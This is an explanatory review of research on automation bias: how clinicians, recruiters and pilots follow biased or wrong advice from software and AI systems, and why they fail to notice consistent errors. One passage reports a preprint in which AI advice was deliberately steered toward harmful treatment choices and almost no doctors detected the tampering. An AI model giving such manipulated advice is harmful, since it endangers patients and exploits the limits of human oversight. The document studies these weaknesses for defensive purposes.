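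The average score rose from 47% to 65% for the White man and from 63% to 80% for the Black woman, almost identical gains of 0.72 and 0.70 of a question out of four. Much of the improvement came from the triage question. At first, only 12% of the doctors chose the correct answer, which was to give a full dose of aspirin and send the patient to the emergency department. Another 62% chose a stress test within two or three days, and 26% asked the patient to come back in a week, so every doctor who got the question wrong under-triaged the patient.

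Goh and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 improved decisions without introducing or worsening bias, but the doctors in their trial had no biased advice to resist. The prepared response was the same for both patients, and repeated checks found no sign that the model's suggestions changed with race or gender. The trial instead tested whether doctors accept good advice as readily for one patient as for another, and it found no evidence of a difference. With 25 doctors in each group and a single case, it could easily have missed a moderate difference. Race and sex also changed together, so opposite effects could have cancelled out.

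The doctors scored higher with the Black woman from the start, although an earlier study using the same videos had found bias in doctors' answers. Goh and colleagues suggest the doctors may have behaved differently because a researcher was watching them. The equal gains left this gap almost unchanged, so even sound advice that everyone accepts equally may not narrow an existing gap.

ChatGPT's advice had worsened by May 2024. When the researchers repeated their prompts that month, the model sometimes recommended the stress test, the same under-triage that most of the doctors had chosen at first. The doctors in the trial never saw that answer, but most would have had little reason to question it because it matched their own.

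### Hiring advice with and against the stereotype

Neither medical experiment varied the strength of the bias or tested a bias that ran against the usual stereotype. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) did both in *No Thoughts Just AI*, a study of hiring. They recruited 575 people online, 528 of whom provided usable data, and had them shortlist candidates for 16 occupations, half of them high-paying and high-status. Each time, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three candidates. Two candidates were White men, two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men with similar qualifications, and the fifth was unqualified. Names and club memberships indicated race.

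Participants made one shortlist without advice and three with simulated AI recommendations (one balanced, one moderately biased and one severely biased). Wilson and colleagues based the moderate level on how three real language models ranked the résumés. In the severe conditions, the system recommended every qualified candidate of one race and none of the other. The table gives the results for high-status jobs.

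| Recommendations | Share favouring White candidates | Probability of a mostly White choice |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias toward White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderate bias toward the other group | 26% | 25% |
| White candidates only | 100% | 90% |
| Other group only | 0% | 9% |

As in the mental-health experiment, people without advice showed no clear racial preference in these jobs. With advice, they reproduced a moderate bias almost exactly, and were slightly less biased than the system only when its bias was extreme. Even people who called the recommendations poor were 44.6% less likely to prefer White candidates when the system recommended only non-White candidates than when they had no advice.

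These figures probably overstate how closely a nurse would follow a triage system. The qualified candidates were about equally good, so the résumés gave participants no reason to reject a recommendation, and the advice served as a tie-breaker. Anyone who accepted both candidates from a severely biased system ended up with a shortlist dominated by one race. In triage, a patient's pulse and blood pressure may give the nurse a reason to reject the software's advice. The hiring results are a better guide to borderline cases, where the advice can decide which patient waits.

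Another reason for caution is that each person saw only two biased sets of recommendations, too few to reveal a pattern. Wilson and colleagues also discarded about a third of the shortlists, some because participants had picked the unqualified candidate and others because the recommendations shown to the first wave contained an error.

Half of the participants first took an implicit association test, a timed sorting task that measures unconscious associations, here between race and status. Taking it first seemed to make people about 13% more likely to choose candidates who didn't fit the stereotype for the job, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. The effect was also small compared with that of the recommendations.

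### Professionals who knew that the software discriminated

The hiring participants had to discover the bias for themselves, but researchers disclosed it in an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). The researchers recruited 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The applicants were members of the public who had earlier done sums against the clock or decided how much of a loan to repay. Professionals earned more if they picked someone who had done well.

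Some of the professionals worked alone. Others used either a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality, or a "generic" one that used both, strongly favouring men and to a lesser extent Germans. The researchers warned users of the generic system that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed the grade that each applicant received for being a man or a woman.

The professionals favoured women when working alone. This preference disappeared when they used the fair system and turned into discrimination against women when they used the generic one. Their choices with the generic system also disadvantaged Italians. They followed neither system closely. Even when a system graded one applicant two points higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned significantly more by always following the advice.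 Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take advice from software, rather than automation bias.

The professionals had only a modest preference for women, so the advice reversed it even though they gave the advice little weight. A hospital therefore can't conclude that a biased triage tool is harmless just because its nurses often overrule it.

Triage differs from hiring in one respect that ought to make biased advice easier to resist. On its training data, the generic hiring system predicted performance more accurately than the fair one (91% against 85%), so professionals had a financial reason to accept its discrimination. In interviews afterwards, they put their company's interests above their own view of fairness. A triage score that ranks Black patients too low underestimates how ill they are, so a nurse who corrects it doesn't have to choose between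 accuracy and fairness.

### When advice fits a stereotype

People may also follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype, which is called selective adherence. Gaudeul and colleagues review two experiments in which participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. Participants showed no general automation bias. In the second experiment, however, they were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert.

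Selective adherence could make a hospital's triage decisions unfair even if its software is fair. Suppose the software ranks 10% of patients too low in every ethnic group. If nurses correct most of these errors for White patients but fewer for Black patients, because they expect Black patients to exaggerate their pain, under-triage will be more common among Black patients, and testing the software alone will not reveal the disparity.

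Other experiments don't show this pattern. Wilson and colleagues' participants followed severely biased advice about high-status jobs just as closely when it went against the stereotype as when it agreed with it (91% and 90%). Neither their unconscious associations nor their stated beliefs about race and status helped predict their choices. The doctors in Goh and colleagues' study improved equally with both patients. The mental-health experiment can't show whether people resist a bias they don't expect, because its biased model always erred in the direction of the stereotype. A version that recommended the police too often for White men would test this.

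Gaudeul and colleagues' evidence is harder to interpret. They write that professionals followed the generic system more often when it favored the same patients they did. But personal preferences affected choices by the same amount with and without software, which suggests that the effects of advice and prejudice add together. Someone who prefers men will agree more often with a system that favors men, even if the system influences everyone equally.

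The results may conflict because the predictions about teachers contradicted other evidence, while the hiring advice mostly broke ties. A stereotype may matter more when people must choose which of two contradictory sources to believe. Triage often involves such choices, so the hiring study's finding of no selective adherence is only weak reassurance for hospitals.

The experiments also differ in how closely people followed biased advice. Wilson and colleagues' participants copied it closely, while Gaudeul and colleagues' professionals mostly relied on their own judgement. The two groups differed in expertise, payment and time pressure, so the cause of the difference is unclear. The warning about discrimination does not seem to explain it. If the warning had helped people single out bad advice, they should have followed the generic system less than the fair one, but they followed both to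 the same extent.

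## Why people fail to notice a consistent error

A nurse who has been warned only that software may discriminate still doesn't know which of its recommendations to reject. She could work that out if she noticed that the errors mostly affected one kind of patient, but she would need to see far more patients than she does in one shift to be confident of that pattern.

### How many patients it takes

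Suppose that a system's advice is right for 90% of patients in one group and 75% in another. A researcher looking for such a gap would normally accept a 5% risk of finding one where none exists, and would want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of finding the gap if it is real. The number of patients needed in each group is then roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracy rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the standard values for a 5% risk and 80% power. With rates of 0.90 and 0.75, the formula gives about 97 patients per group. A gap of only five points, between 90% and 85%, would take about 680 per group.

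The two groups are rarely the same size in real hospitals. If the disadvantaged group makes up a tenth of all patients, finding the 15-point gap takes about 69 patients from that group and 620 others. A nurse who sorts 30 patients a shift would need 23 shifts and a record of whether the advice was right each time. Her impression of recent cases is a poor substitute for that record. If the advice is 75% accurate for the disadvantaged group, there is about a one in four chance that it will be wrong at most once in ten of those patients, and one error in ten is what she would expect from a system that is right 90% of the time.

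She could find the bias sooner by watching the direction of the errors. If the software were equally likely to rate patients too high or too low, six errors in a row would all go the same way only about 3% of the time. If a quarter of the advice for a group is wrong, she would need to see about 24 of its patients, on average, to encounter six errors. But this works only if she already suspects that group. Otherwise, she could compare patients by age, sex, language, insurance or means of arrival, and some comparisons may show a pattern by chance. If she checked 20 unrelated characteristics, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, she would have about a 64% chance of at least one false alarm.

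### Knowing how common a disease is

Staff can sometimes detect a bias without learning what happened to any patient. If a tool suggests dengue fever for a third of feverish patients in a region where dengue is rare, much of its advice must be wrong. Staff can notice this only if they consider how common the disease is. People often don't, a failure psychologists call base-rate neglect. In a well-known example, a mammogram detects 80% of breast cancers and correctly clears 90% of healthy women. If 1% of the women screened have cancer, only about 7% of those with a positive result have it, but many people, including doctors, assume the figure is close to 80%.

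*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) reports an online experiment with 46 lay people that combined base-rate neglect with class imbalance, a common fault in software where the training data contain too few examples of some outcomes and the system therefore favours the others. Participants read lists of symptoms and judged whether invented patients had a cold, influenza or dengue, first alone and then with advice. The advice came from a model trained on balanced data or from one trained on too many dengue cases.

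Participants learned to rely on the balanced model more appropriately over time, but the imbalanced model disrupted this learning. Von Felten and colleagues also report that the imbalance and participants' neglect of base rates reinforced each other. The researchers had predicted that people would find it harder to tell right advice from wrong when so much of it named the same disease. The evidence is preliminary because the sample was small and the researchers added the analysis of change over time after registering their plans.

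Even perfect knowledge of base rates would not reveal a bias that leaves the totals looking normal. For example, a triage system could rate one group too low and another too high, so that the errors cancel out in the totals.

### Outcomes that come late or never

Most checks therefore depend on outcomes, but triage staff see few outcomes. A nurse assigns a level in minutes, while the diagnosis may come hours later from a doctor on another ward, after the nurse has gone home. A patient she wrongly sends away may go to a different hospital. If she learns the truth about only one patient in five, the 23 shifts become 115. That fifth will probably also be unrepresentative, since a collapse in the waiting room gets more attention than an unnecessarily slow recovery.

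Advice can also prevent the outcome that would have proved it wrong. Suppose 100 patients each have a 60% chance of surviving in intensive care and a 35% chance on an ordinary ward. The software puts their chance in intensive care at 40%, and their doctors accept that estimate. Only about 17 of the 100 would get an intensive care bed, according to the curve that Laxar and colleagues fitted to the decisions of doctors in Vienna. The other 83 would go to the ward, where about 54 would die. To the staff, these deaths would seem to confirm the software's low estimate, even though deaths on the ward are not evidence about survival in intensive care.

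The 17 admitted patients could reveal the error, since about ten of them would survive instead of the expected seven. But even if the 40% estimate were correct, ten or more would survive about one time in eleven. The doctors could also attribute the good result to having picked the strongest candidates.

Over-triage is easier to discover than under-triage because staff can see when a patient in intensive care does not need the bed. If a patient who would have done better in intensive care is sent elsewhere, nobody can observe how he would have fared there. Staff who learn from what they see may therefore correct a system that is too cautious sooner than one that leaves sick patients waiting.

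### Doctors who saw every outcome

People might still find a consistent error if they learned every outcome at once. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this in two experiments with doctors recruited through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. After excluding people who failed attention checks, the researchers had 105 doctors in the first experiment and 118 in the second, with an average of 13.1 and 10.6 years of practice, respectively. They relied on participants' own reports that they were doctors.

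Each doctor saw 60 fictional patients with a fictional disease and could give them an unproven drug. The doctors read in the instructions that an AI system had classified 30 patients as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as less sensitive. The classification was false, as both groups responded identically. For each patient, the doctor saw the label, decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. At the end, the doctor rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

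The right way to judge such a drug is to compare recovery with and without it:

effectiveness = P(recovery | treated) − P(recovery | untreated)

The first term is the share of treated patients who recover, and the second is the share of untreated patients who do. As *When Success Is Not Enough* explains, a larger difference is stronger evidence that the treatment causes recovery. In the first experiment, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered, so the effectiveness was 0.5 and the correct rating was 50. In the second, 70% of both groups recovered, so the drug had no effect and the correct rating was 0.

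| | Labelled high sensitivity | Labelled low sensitivity | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: share of patients treated | 89.3% | 55.7% | |
| Experiment 1: effectiveness rating | 69.5 | 51 | 50 |
| Experiment 2: share of patients treated | 78.3% | 36.8% | |
| Experiment 2: effectiveness rating | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

In both experiments, doctors treated patients with the high label far more often and thought the drug worked better for them. The false label caused harm in the first experiment, where the drug was useful. At these treatment rates, about 65% of patients with the high label would recover, compared with 48% of those with the low label.

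In the first experiment, the doctors judged the drug's effectiveness for low-label patients almost exactly right but overrated it for the favoured group. Yet they withheld the drug from 44% of the low-label patients, even though they considered it moderately effective for them. A hospital that only asked its doctors how well a treatment worked for the disadvantaged group would have found nothing wrong.

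Vinas and colleagues found that neither doctors' general attitudes to AI nor how reliable they thought this system was predicted how much treatment depended on the label. They had expected doctors with a better opinion of AI to follow the labels more closely. After 60 patients, the doctors in the first experiment still rated the reliability of the false classification at 3.65 out of 5 on average.

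### How following the label shaped the evidence

The doctors' decisions determined what evidence they collected. The next table applies the programmed recovery rates to the average treatment rates, with patient counts rounded to whole numbers.

| | Treated | Of these, recovered | Untreated | Of these, recovered | Recovery in whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, high label | 27 | 19 | 3 | 1 | 65% |
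| Experiment 1, low label | 17 | 12 | 13 | 3 | 48% |
| Experiment 2, high label | 23 | 16 | 7 | 5 | 70% |
| Experiment 2, low label | 11 | 8 | 19 | 13 | 70% |

A doctor who treats 89% of 30 patients leaves only about three untreated for comparison. If each has a 20% chance of recovering, there is about an even chance that none of them will, which would make the drug look better than it is. A more serious problem in the first experiment was that high-label patients did better because they received more of the drug, so simply counting recoveries in each group would have seemed to confirm the label.

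Group totals can't explain the results of the second experiment, because both groups recovered at the same rate however many patients a doctor treated. The average doctor saw about 19 untreated patients with the low label. About 13 of them recovered, but the doctor still rated the useless drug at 47 for that group. Psychologists call this an illusion of causality, a belief that one event causes another when it doesn't. It is more likely when people often use a treatment and patients often recover without it. Vinas and colleagues chose a high recovery rate for this reason, so the experiment shows what happens under conditions that favour the illusion.

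The doctors may have judged the drug mainly by the patients who had received it. Their ratings for the high-label group, 69.5 and 67.6, are close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered in both experiments. Some may have taken "effectiveness" to mean that percentage, in which case their error was smaller than the ratings suggest. *Interpretation of ambiguous trials along with reasoning strategy* found a similar habit when people judged a treatment that had no effect. The more patients they regarded as cured, the better they rated the treatment, but their ratings were not significantly related to the difference between treated and untreated patients.

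An earlier experiment helps separate the effect of the label from that of unequal treatment. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2025), in *The combined effect of patient classification systems and availability of resources*, gave a similar task to 99 lay people, without attributing the labels to AI. They told 47 participants that the budget for the drug was tight and 52 that it was ample, although both budgets were enough to treat all 60 patients. Participants who were told the budget was tight saved the drug for patients with the high label. They then rated it as less effective for the low-label group than the other participants did, and the smaller number of doses they had given statistically accounted for this difference.

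Participants with the ample budget treated both groups at similar rates, which gave them a much fairer comparison. They still rated the drug as more effective for patients with the high label, although the researchers had expected this evidence to correct the false label. A hospital that treated both groups equally for a trial period therefore could not count on its staff to notice that the label was wrong. The tight-budget result is equally relevant to triage, where shortages push staff to concentrate care on the patients with the best scores and so learn less about everyone else.

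### Bias or sensible deference

Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that the doctors may have acted sensibly in deferring to the AI system. They knew nothing about the disease or the drug, and the system seemed to be their only source of information about the disease. Nobody had told them that it was experimental, so they probably assumed that someone had validated it. Doctors learn to follow established classifications and protocols unless they have a strong reason not to, because a protocol usually draws on far more patients than one doctor sees. Doctors with research training might have tested the label by treating both groups alike.

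The researchers reply that deference might explain whom the doctors treated but not how they rated the drug, since the doctors could see the recovery rates. This reply is stronger for the second experiment than for the first. In the first, a doctor who began with good reason to trust the label did not see enough evidence to abandon it. Even a doctor who kept a perfect tally of outcomes would have had about 27 treated patients with the high label and 17 with the low label. Equal recovery rates in samples of that size are compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true difference of up to about 28 percentage points in either direction. Treating all 60 patients would have reduced that margin only to about 23 points.

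The evidence against the drug was much clearer in the second experiment. By the same kind of calculation, the results an average doctor saw for low-label patients were compatible with an effect of at most about 34 points, but doctors gave an average rating of 47. For high-label patients, the limit was about 40 points and the rating was 68. It is therefore hard to defend the doctors' overrating of a useless drug as caution, unless they misunderstood the scale. Their belief that one group responded better is easier to defend, but it would be just as harmful if a real system's labels were wrong.

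With real patients, doctors would also have medical histories, other illnesses and the course of the disease to consider, any of which might show that a label makes no sense. The experiments deliberately left these out. But staff who are given advice tend to look at less of this information. Hospital records also don't display an outcome after every decision, so learning from results is much harder at work than it was in the experiments.

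### When people adopt the software's errors

A nurse's judgement is an independent check on the software only if the software hasn't changed that judgement. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) tested whether people keep a system's bias after they stop using the system. Participants looked at images of invented tissue samples made up of dark and light cells and decided whether each came from a patient with a fictitious syndrome. The answer depended simply on which colour had more cells, and participants practised until they could apply this rule.

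In the first of three experiments, 85 psychology students saw a recommendation beside each of 60 samples, and 84 worked alone. The advice was wrong for the ten samples that had one mixture of colours and right for the other 50. None of these ten appeared among the first ten samples, which gave participants time to build some trust. The assisted students misclassified an average of 2.21 of the ten, compared with 0.69 for those working alone.

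Every participant could see the evidence on the screen, with no delay and no missing outcomes, and the system made the same mistake each time. Under these favourable conditions, the assisted students got almost eight of the ten samples right, so they overruled most of the bad advice. The number of errors varied widely between students (standard deviation 3.17), which suggests that a minority made many of them. Students who made more of these errors considered the advice more accurate. In Vinas and colleagues' study, by contrast, doctors' opinions of the system had no clear connection with how closely they followed it.

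The second experiment, with 199 new participants, added 25 samples that everyone classified without help. People who had worked with the biased system kept making its errors. This differs from ordinary over-reliance because they no longer had any advice to rely on. They seem to have learned the system's mistake as though it were part of the rule. The task was much simpler than triage, and the experiment doesn't show how long such a habit would last in a hospital.

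Something similar may happen to clinicians. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes a case reported by Kwong and colleagues, in which a group of clinicians unintentionally changed how they made decisions after repeatedly seeing a model's predictions. The researchers believe that the clinicians had guessed the criteria behind the predictions and begun to use them. This could improve their decisions if the model is good. Outside medicine, *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024) reports that people who repeatedly used biased systems became more biased in several kinds of task.

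The problem also becomes harder to measure once nurses have adopted the software's bias. If months of use have moved a nurse's first judgements toward the software's errors, fewer of them will be correct, so she will switch from a right judgement to a wrong one less often after seeing the advice. The hospital might conclude that its staff had learned to resist bad advice when they had come to agree with it. Researchers could avoid this mistake by comparing the nurses' first judgements with those of nurses who have never used the software.

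### Rejecting bad advice without noticing the pattern

Experienced doctors can correct poor advice when the disease is real and they know it well. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) asked 228 critical-care doctors in the United States to make six difficult decisions about sepsis with advice from an imperfect AI system. Doctors who saw simple recommendations chose the best treatment in 56.3% of decisions, compared with 31.8% if they had always followed the recommendations. This supports the view that the doctors in Vinas and colleagues' study deferred to the label partly because they had no knowledge of their own to check it against.

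A much less reassuring result comes from a 2026 preprint, which has not been peer reviewed, on neurocritical care, the intensive treatment of patients with severe brain injuries and similar conditions. *Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?*, by Hudes, reports that the researchers gave 225 doctors written cases with AI advice and deliberately steered the advice toward a harmful choice for some decisions. Doctors made the harmful choice in 49.4% of those decisions, compared with 2.0% when the advice was sound. Only two of the 225 detected the manipulation.

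The rate of harmful decisions was 2.0% under sound advice, so few of those made under manipulated advice can have been mistakes that the doctors would have made anyway. However, advice deliberately aimed at a harmful choice may be harder to recognise than a model's accidental bias or ordinary mistakes. The number of doctors who noticed the manipulation also depends on how the researchers defined and measured detection, which Hudes does not explain.

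Doctors avoided harm in about half of the targeted decisions, even though fewer than 1% of them realised that someone had tampered with the advice. Many must therefore have rejected a bad recommendation because it didn't suit the patient, without suspecting the source. This protects that patient, but a doctor who treats each bad recommendation as an isolated mistake has no reason to report the system or check the next one more carefully. A colleague who is less sure of the case may then follow the same advice.

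The sepsis system also had a consistent weakness. Sivaraman and colleagues found from the records of 6,928 patients that its recommendations were better overall than the treatment the patients had received, but significantly worse in complex cases.

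## Automation bias: how a recommendation replaces the search for information

A doctor can reject a recommendation that doesn't suit the patient only if she knows enough about the patient to see the mismatch. Automation bias makes her less likely to notice it because people who already have an answer look for less information.

Suppose that triage software suggests level IV for a woman with back pain. The nurse has a plausible answer and other patients waiting, so she asks fewer questions than she would have without the suggestion. She may never learn that the pain began suddenly and that the woman fainted at home, which could mean internal bleeding. Or she may learn both facts but give them little weight because the case already looks mild. Either way, she sends the woman to the waiting room, which is a commission error. If the software only displays warnings for dangerous cases, the absence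 of a warning can also lead her to ask fewer questions and make an omission error.

The difference matters to a hospital because putting the contrary evidence on the screen should help if nurses don't look for it, but a better display will change little if they see it and discount it.

### Experiments in simulated cockpits

Researchers first studied automation bias in aviation. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias*, had professional pilots fly a simulator in which the automation sometimes missed a problem or reported one that didn't exist. Nearly all the pilots shut down an engine in response to a false message that it was on fire, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). When they later explained their decisions, pilots tended to remember confirming signs that had not been there. A hospital that investigates mistakes by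 interviewing staff could get similarly false recollections.

All of these pilots had the automation, so the experiment could not show how much they would have missed without it. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment with 80 students that made this comparison. Each student completed eight simulated flights of about eight minutes each, using a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a map and several gauges. They had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marker. Half the students had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The researchers told them that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six.

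| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Missed events, of the 6 that the aid did not announce | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 (65%) | – |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.0 (94%) | 71.9 (82%) |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid improved overall performance, but students who had it missed far more of the events it failed to announce. Almost a quarter of them followed all six wrong instructions, and only one followed none.

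Students estimated that the aid's instructions were right about 82% of the time, when they were actually right 94% of the time, so exaggerated trust in the aid doesn't explain these errors. They still followed most of the wrong instructions, although the correct reading was on the same screen. Students made more errors if they felt that the aid let them hand over responsibility for the gauges and map, and fewer if they thought it often gave bad instructions.

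The next experiment compared 48 students working alone with 96 working in pairs, again with an aid that failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. Pairs did no better than individuals. On average, participants missed 1.85 of the unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the wrong instructions. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published the same finding in 2000, and also reported that training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors.

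The co-pilots in this experiment had to work through 75 multiplication problems while watching the screen. A nurse who double-checks triage decisions while looking after her own patients is in a similar position, so the result is more relevant to her than to a reviewer who has nothing else to do.

### Unseen evidence and discounted evidence

To test whether people overlook contrary evidence or discount it, Skitka then gave them both sources of information in writing. Seventy students imagined flying an aircraft whose computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed that the other engine was failing. In each of 18 versions, they read how often the computer and the gauges were right and chose which engine to shut down. On a scale from −1 (always following the gauges) to +1 (always following the computer), their average was 0.01. Similar experiments about a car and a nuclear power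 plant gave averages of −0.01 and 0.04.

In the aircraft version, students mostly followed whichever source was more reliable. Because people showed no general preference for the computer when both sources were equally visible, Skitka concludes that those in the flight experiments had failed to look at the other instruments before acting. The tissue-sample experiment by Vicente and Matute fits this explanation, because all the evidence was in plain view and the assisted students overruled most of the bad advice.

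The evidence for Skitka's conclusion is indirect, however. The written scenarios removed the effort of searching, but they also removed time pressure and competing tasks, and they gave the reliability of each source as a percentage. A nurse isn't told that a patient's account of his pain is right 80% of the time. If she doesn't know how far to trust the patient or the software, she could see the contrary evidence and still discount it.

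Students also preferred to act in the car and nuclear scenarios. They leaned toward the computer when only the computer indicated that the reactor was overheating (0.36), and toward the gauges when only the gauges did (−0.38). Some of the commission errors in the flight experiments may therefore reflect this preference, because the aid generally recommended acting when the instruments gave no reason to act.

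In triage, the same preference for action would make people more willing to accept over-triage than under-triage. This seems to conflict with the warning in *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* that people search least after a machine calls a case normal. Both could be true, because the students in the scenarios already knew about the possible fault, and a preference for action can protect a patient only if someone has noticed a reason to act.

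### Attention and the effort of checking

In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), the psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey argue that automation bias overlaps with complacency, an older term in aviation research for poor monitoring of a system that usually works. They argue that both depend on how people divide their attention. Someone with several tasks pays less attention to the one the automation handles well and more to the others. Whenever this seems to do no harm, the habit grows stronger. The person may stop looking at a gauge, or look at it without taking in what it shows.

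This would explain why the students neglected instruments they knew were accurate. It also means that a log of a nurse opening a patient's chart is weak evidence that she checked the advice.

Alberdi et al. (2009) argue that complacency is often the wrong explanation for omission errors with computerised alerts, which may instead result from how people make decisions under uncertainty. How someone uses the computer's help depends on the case, the person's skills and the tool's design. For example, the absence of an alarm is evidence that a patient doesn't have the condition. Suppose that 10% of a group of patients have sepsis, and that an alarm detects 80% of those cases but also sounds for 10% of the other patients. Only about 2.4% of the patients with no alarm have sepsis, so it is sensible for a nurse to examine them less closely than the rest.

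Her approach becomes dangerous if the alarm works less well for some patients. If it detects only half the sepsis cases in one group, about 5.8% of that group's patients with no alarm have sepsis, more than twice the share she expects. If she trusts the absence of an alarm equally for every patient, she will miss more cases in that group, even if she is neither lazy nor prejudiced. Telling her which patients' sepsis the alarm is more likely to miss would help more than telling her to be more vigilant.

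Parasuraman and Manzey link complacency to competition between tasks. Lyell and Coiera reviewed 40 studies, six of them from health care, in *Automation bias and verification complexity* (2017) and questioned whether automation bias requires competing tasks. They found the bias among people who had only one task, typically a diagnosis that was hard to verify. The effort of checking advice can therefore be enough on its own to discourage people from doing so.

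Some triage advice takes much more effort to check than other advice. A nurse can check a fever alert by looking at one temperature reading, but a doctor checking a 40% estimate of survival has to reassess the patient, which is the work the estimate was meant to save. Advice is probably hardest to check in complex cases, where the sepsis system studied by Sivaraman and colleagues was weakest.

### Prescriptions and electrocardiograms

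Researchers have found the same two kinds of error in medicine. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012) reviewed 74 studies of automation bias from medicine and other fields. In the pooled results of clinical experiments, wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% compared with working without the software. They also identified workload, time limits and task difficulty as conditions that affect over-reliance.

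Lyell and colleagues tested some of these conditions directly in the prescribing experiment in which incorrect support raised errors by 86.6%. They had 120 medical students write prescriptions in a simulated electronic system, with correct alerts, incorrect alerts or none. The students missed dangerous prescriptions when the system gave no warning and accepted false alerts. Harder scenarios and interruptions did not make them more prone to either error.

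When the decision support was incorrect or absent, students who missed errors reported less mental effort than those who caught them. This doesn't fit the idea that people follow bad advice because they are overloaded. The students who missed errors may have put too little effort into a task they thought was under control. If so, giving staff fewer patients would not be enough to make them check the advice. But the medical students were in a simulation, without patients waiting, so the experiment can't rule out that heavy workloads have an effect in hospitals.

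Many machines that record electrocardiograms, which are tracings of the heart's electrical activity, print a suggested diagnosis on the tracing, so the doctor sees it at the same time as the evidence. *Black Box Warning* (Schwartz, Link and colleagues, 2023) describes a study of patients' tracings that the computer had wrongly classified as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and in 10% this led to unnecessary drugs to control the rhythm or prevent blood clots. They caught the other three-quarters of the mistakes, even though a mistaken reading can look like a finding that needs treatment.

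### Mammograms with planted errors

With the electrocardiograms, doctors might have made some of the computer's mistakes without its help. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) controlled the mistakes in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, the experiment mentioned earlier in which accuracy fell sharply. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale on which higher categories mean a greater suspicion of cancer. The radiologists believed that an AI system had suggested a category for each mammogram, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

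| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference to accuracy when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but still got more than half of these images wrong.

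The radiologists could see the whole mammogram throughout, which complicates Skitka's explanation. They still had to search it for faint signs and judge what those signs meant. A suggested category could have ended that search early or changed how an ambiguous shadow looked to them, and the ratings alone can't show which happened.

The drop in accuracy overstates the harm because every radiologist saw a suggestion for every image, so part of the drop reflects the benefit of correct suggestions. Part may also come from the 12 images being harder than the others. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this kind of evidence a "signal", its label for findings from single studies or from designs open to confounding. A system that was wrong for 30% of images would also be a poor product, though a more accurate one might mislead people more because they would have more reason to trust it.

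An AI system's omissions can be just as harmful as its false suggestions. The same review reports that readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI had missed a cancer.

### Doctors with flawed advice from a language model

A language model can explain its answer fluently, which makes a wrong answer harder to recognise from how it reads. Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested how such errors affect diagnosis in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial with doctors trained to use AI. The doctors worked through six written cases and could choose whether to consult advice from ChatGPT-4o, the model named in the trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?* (2025). The researchers planted errors in one group's advice on three of the cases and planted none in the other group's.

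In a trial reported by AI-Rx, a healthcare newsletter, doctors with sound AI advice scored an average of 84.9%, and those with flawed advice scored 14 percentage points lower. The flawed-advice group's share of correct leading diagnoses was also 18.3 points lower. The newsletter describes the 14-point difference as a reduction "from AI exposure", but both groups had access to AI, so the trial doesn't show how the doctors would have scored without it.

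If the flawed advice did not affect the three cases without planted errors, scores on the other three must have fallen by about 28 points. Scores fell even though the doctors had trained for the task and could choose whether to consult the model. Qazi's group has since tested a prompt meant to make doctors examine the advice more carefully, in a trial with 72 doctors titled *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*.

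Doctors can also make too little use of a language model. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on difficult cases and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 92%. If these doctors had tended to accept the model's answers, their scores should have been much closer to 92%. But they had to write their own questions for the model, whereas the doctors in Qazi and colleagues' trial could read a finished recommendation. Some may therefore never have got the model's best answer.

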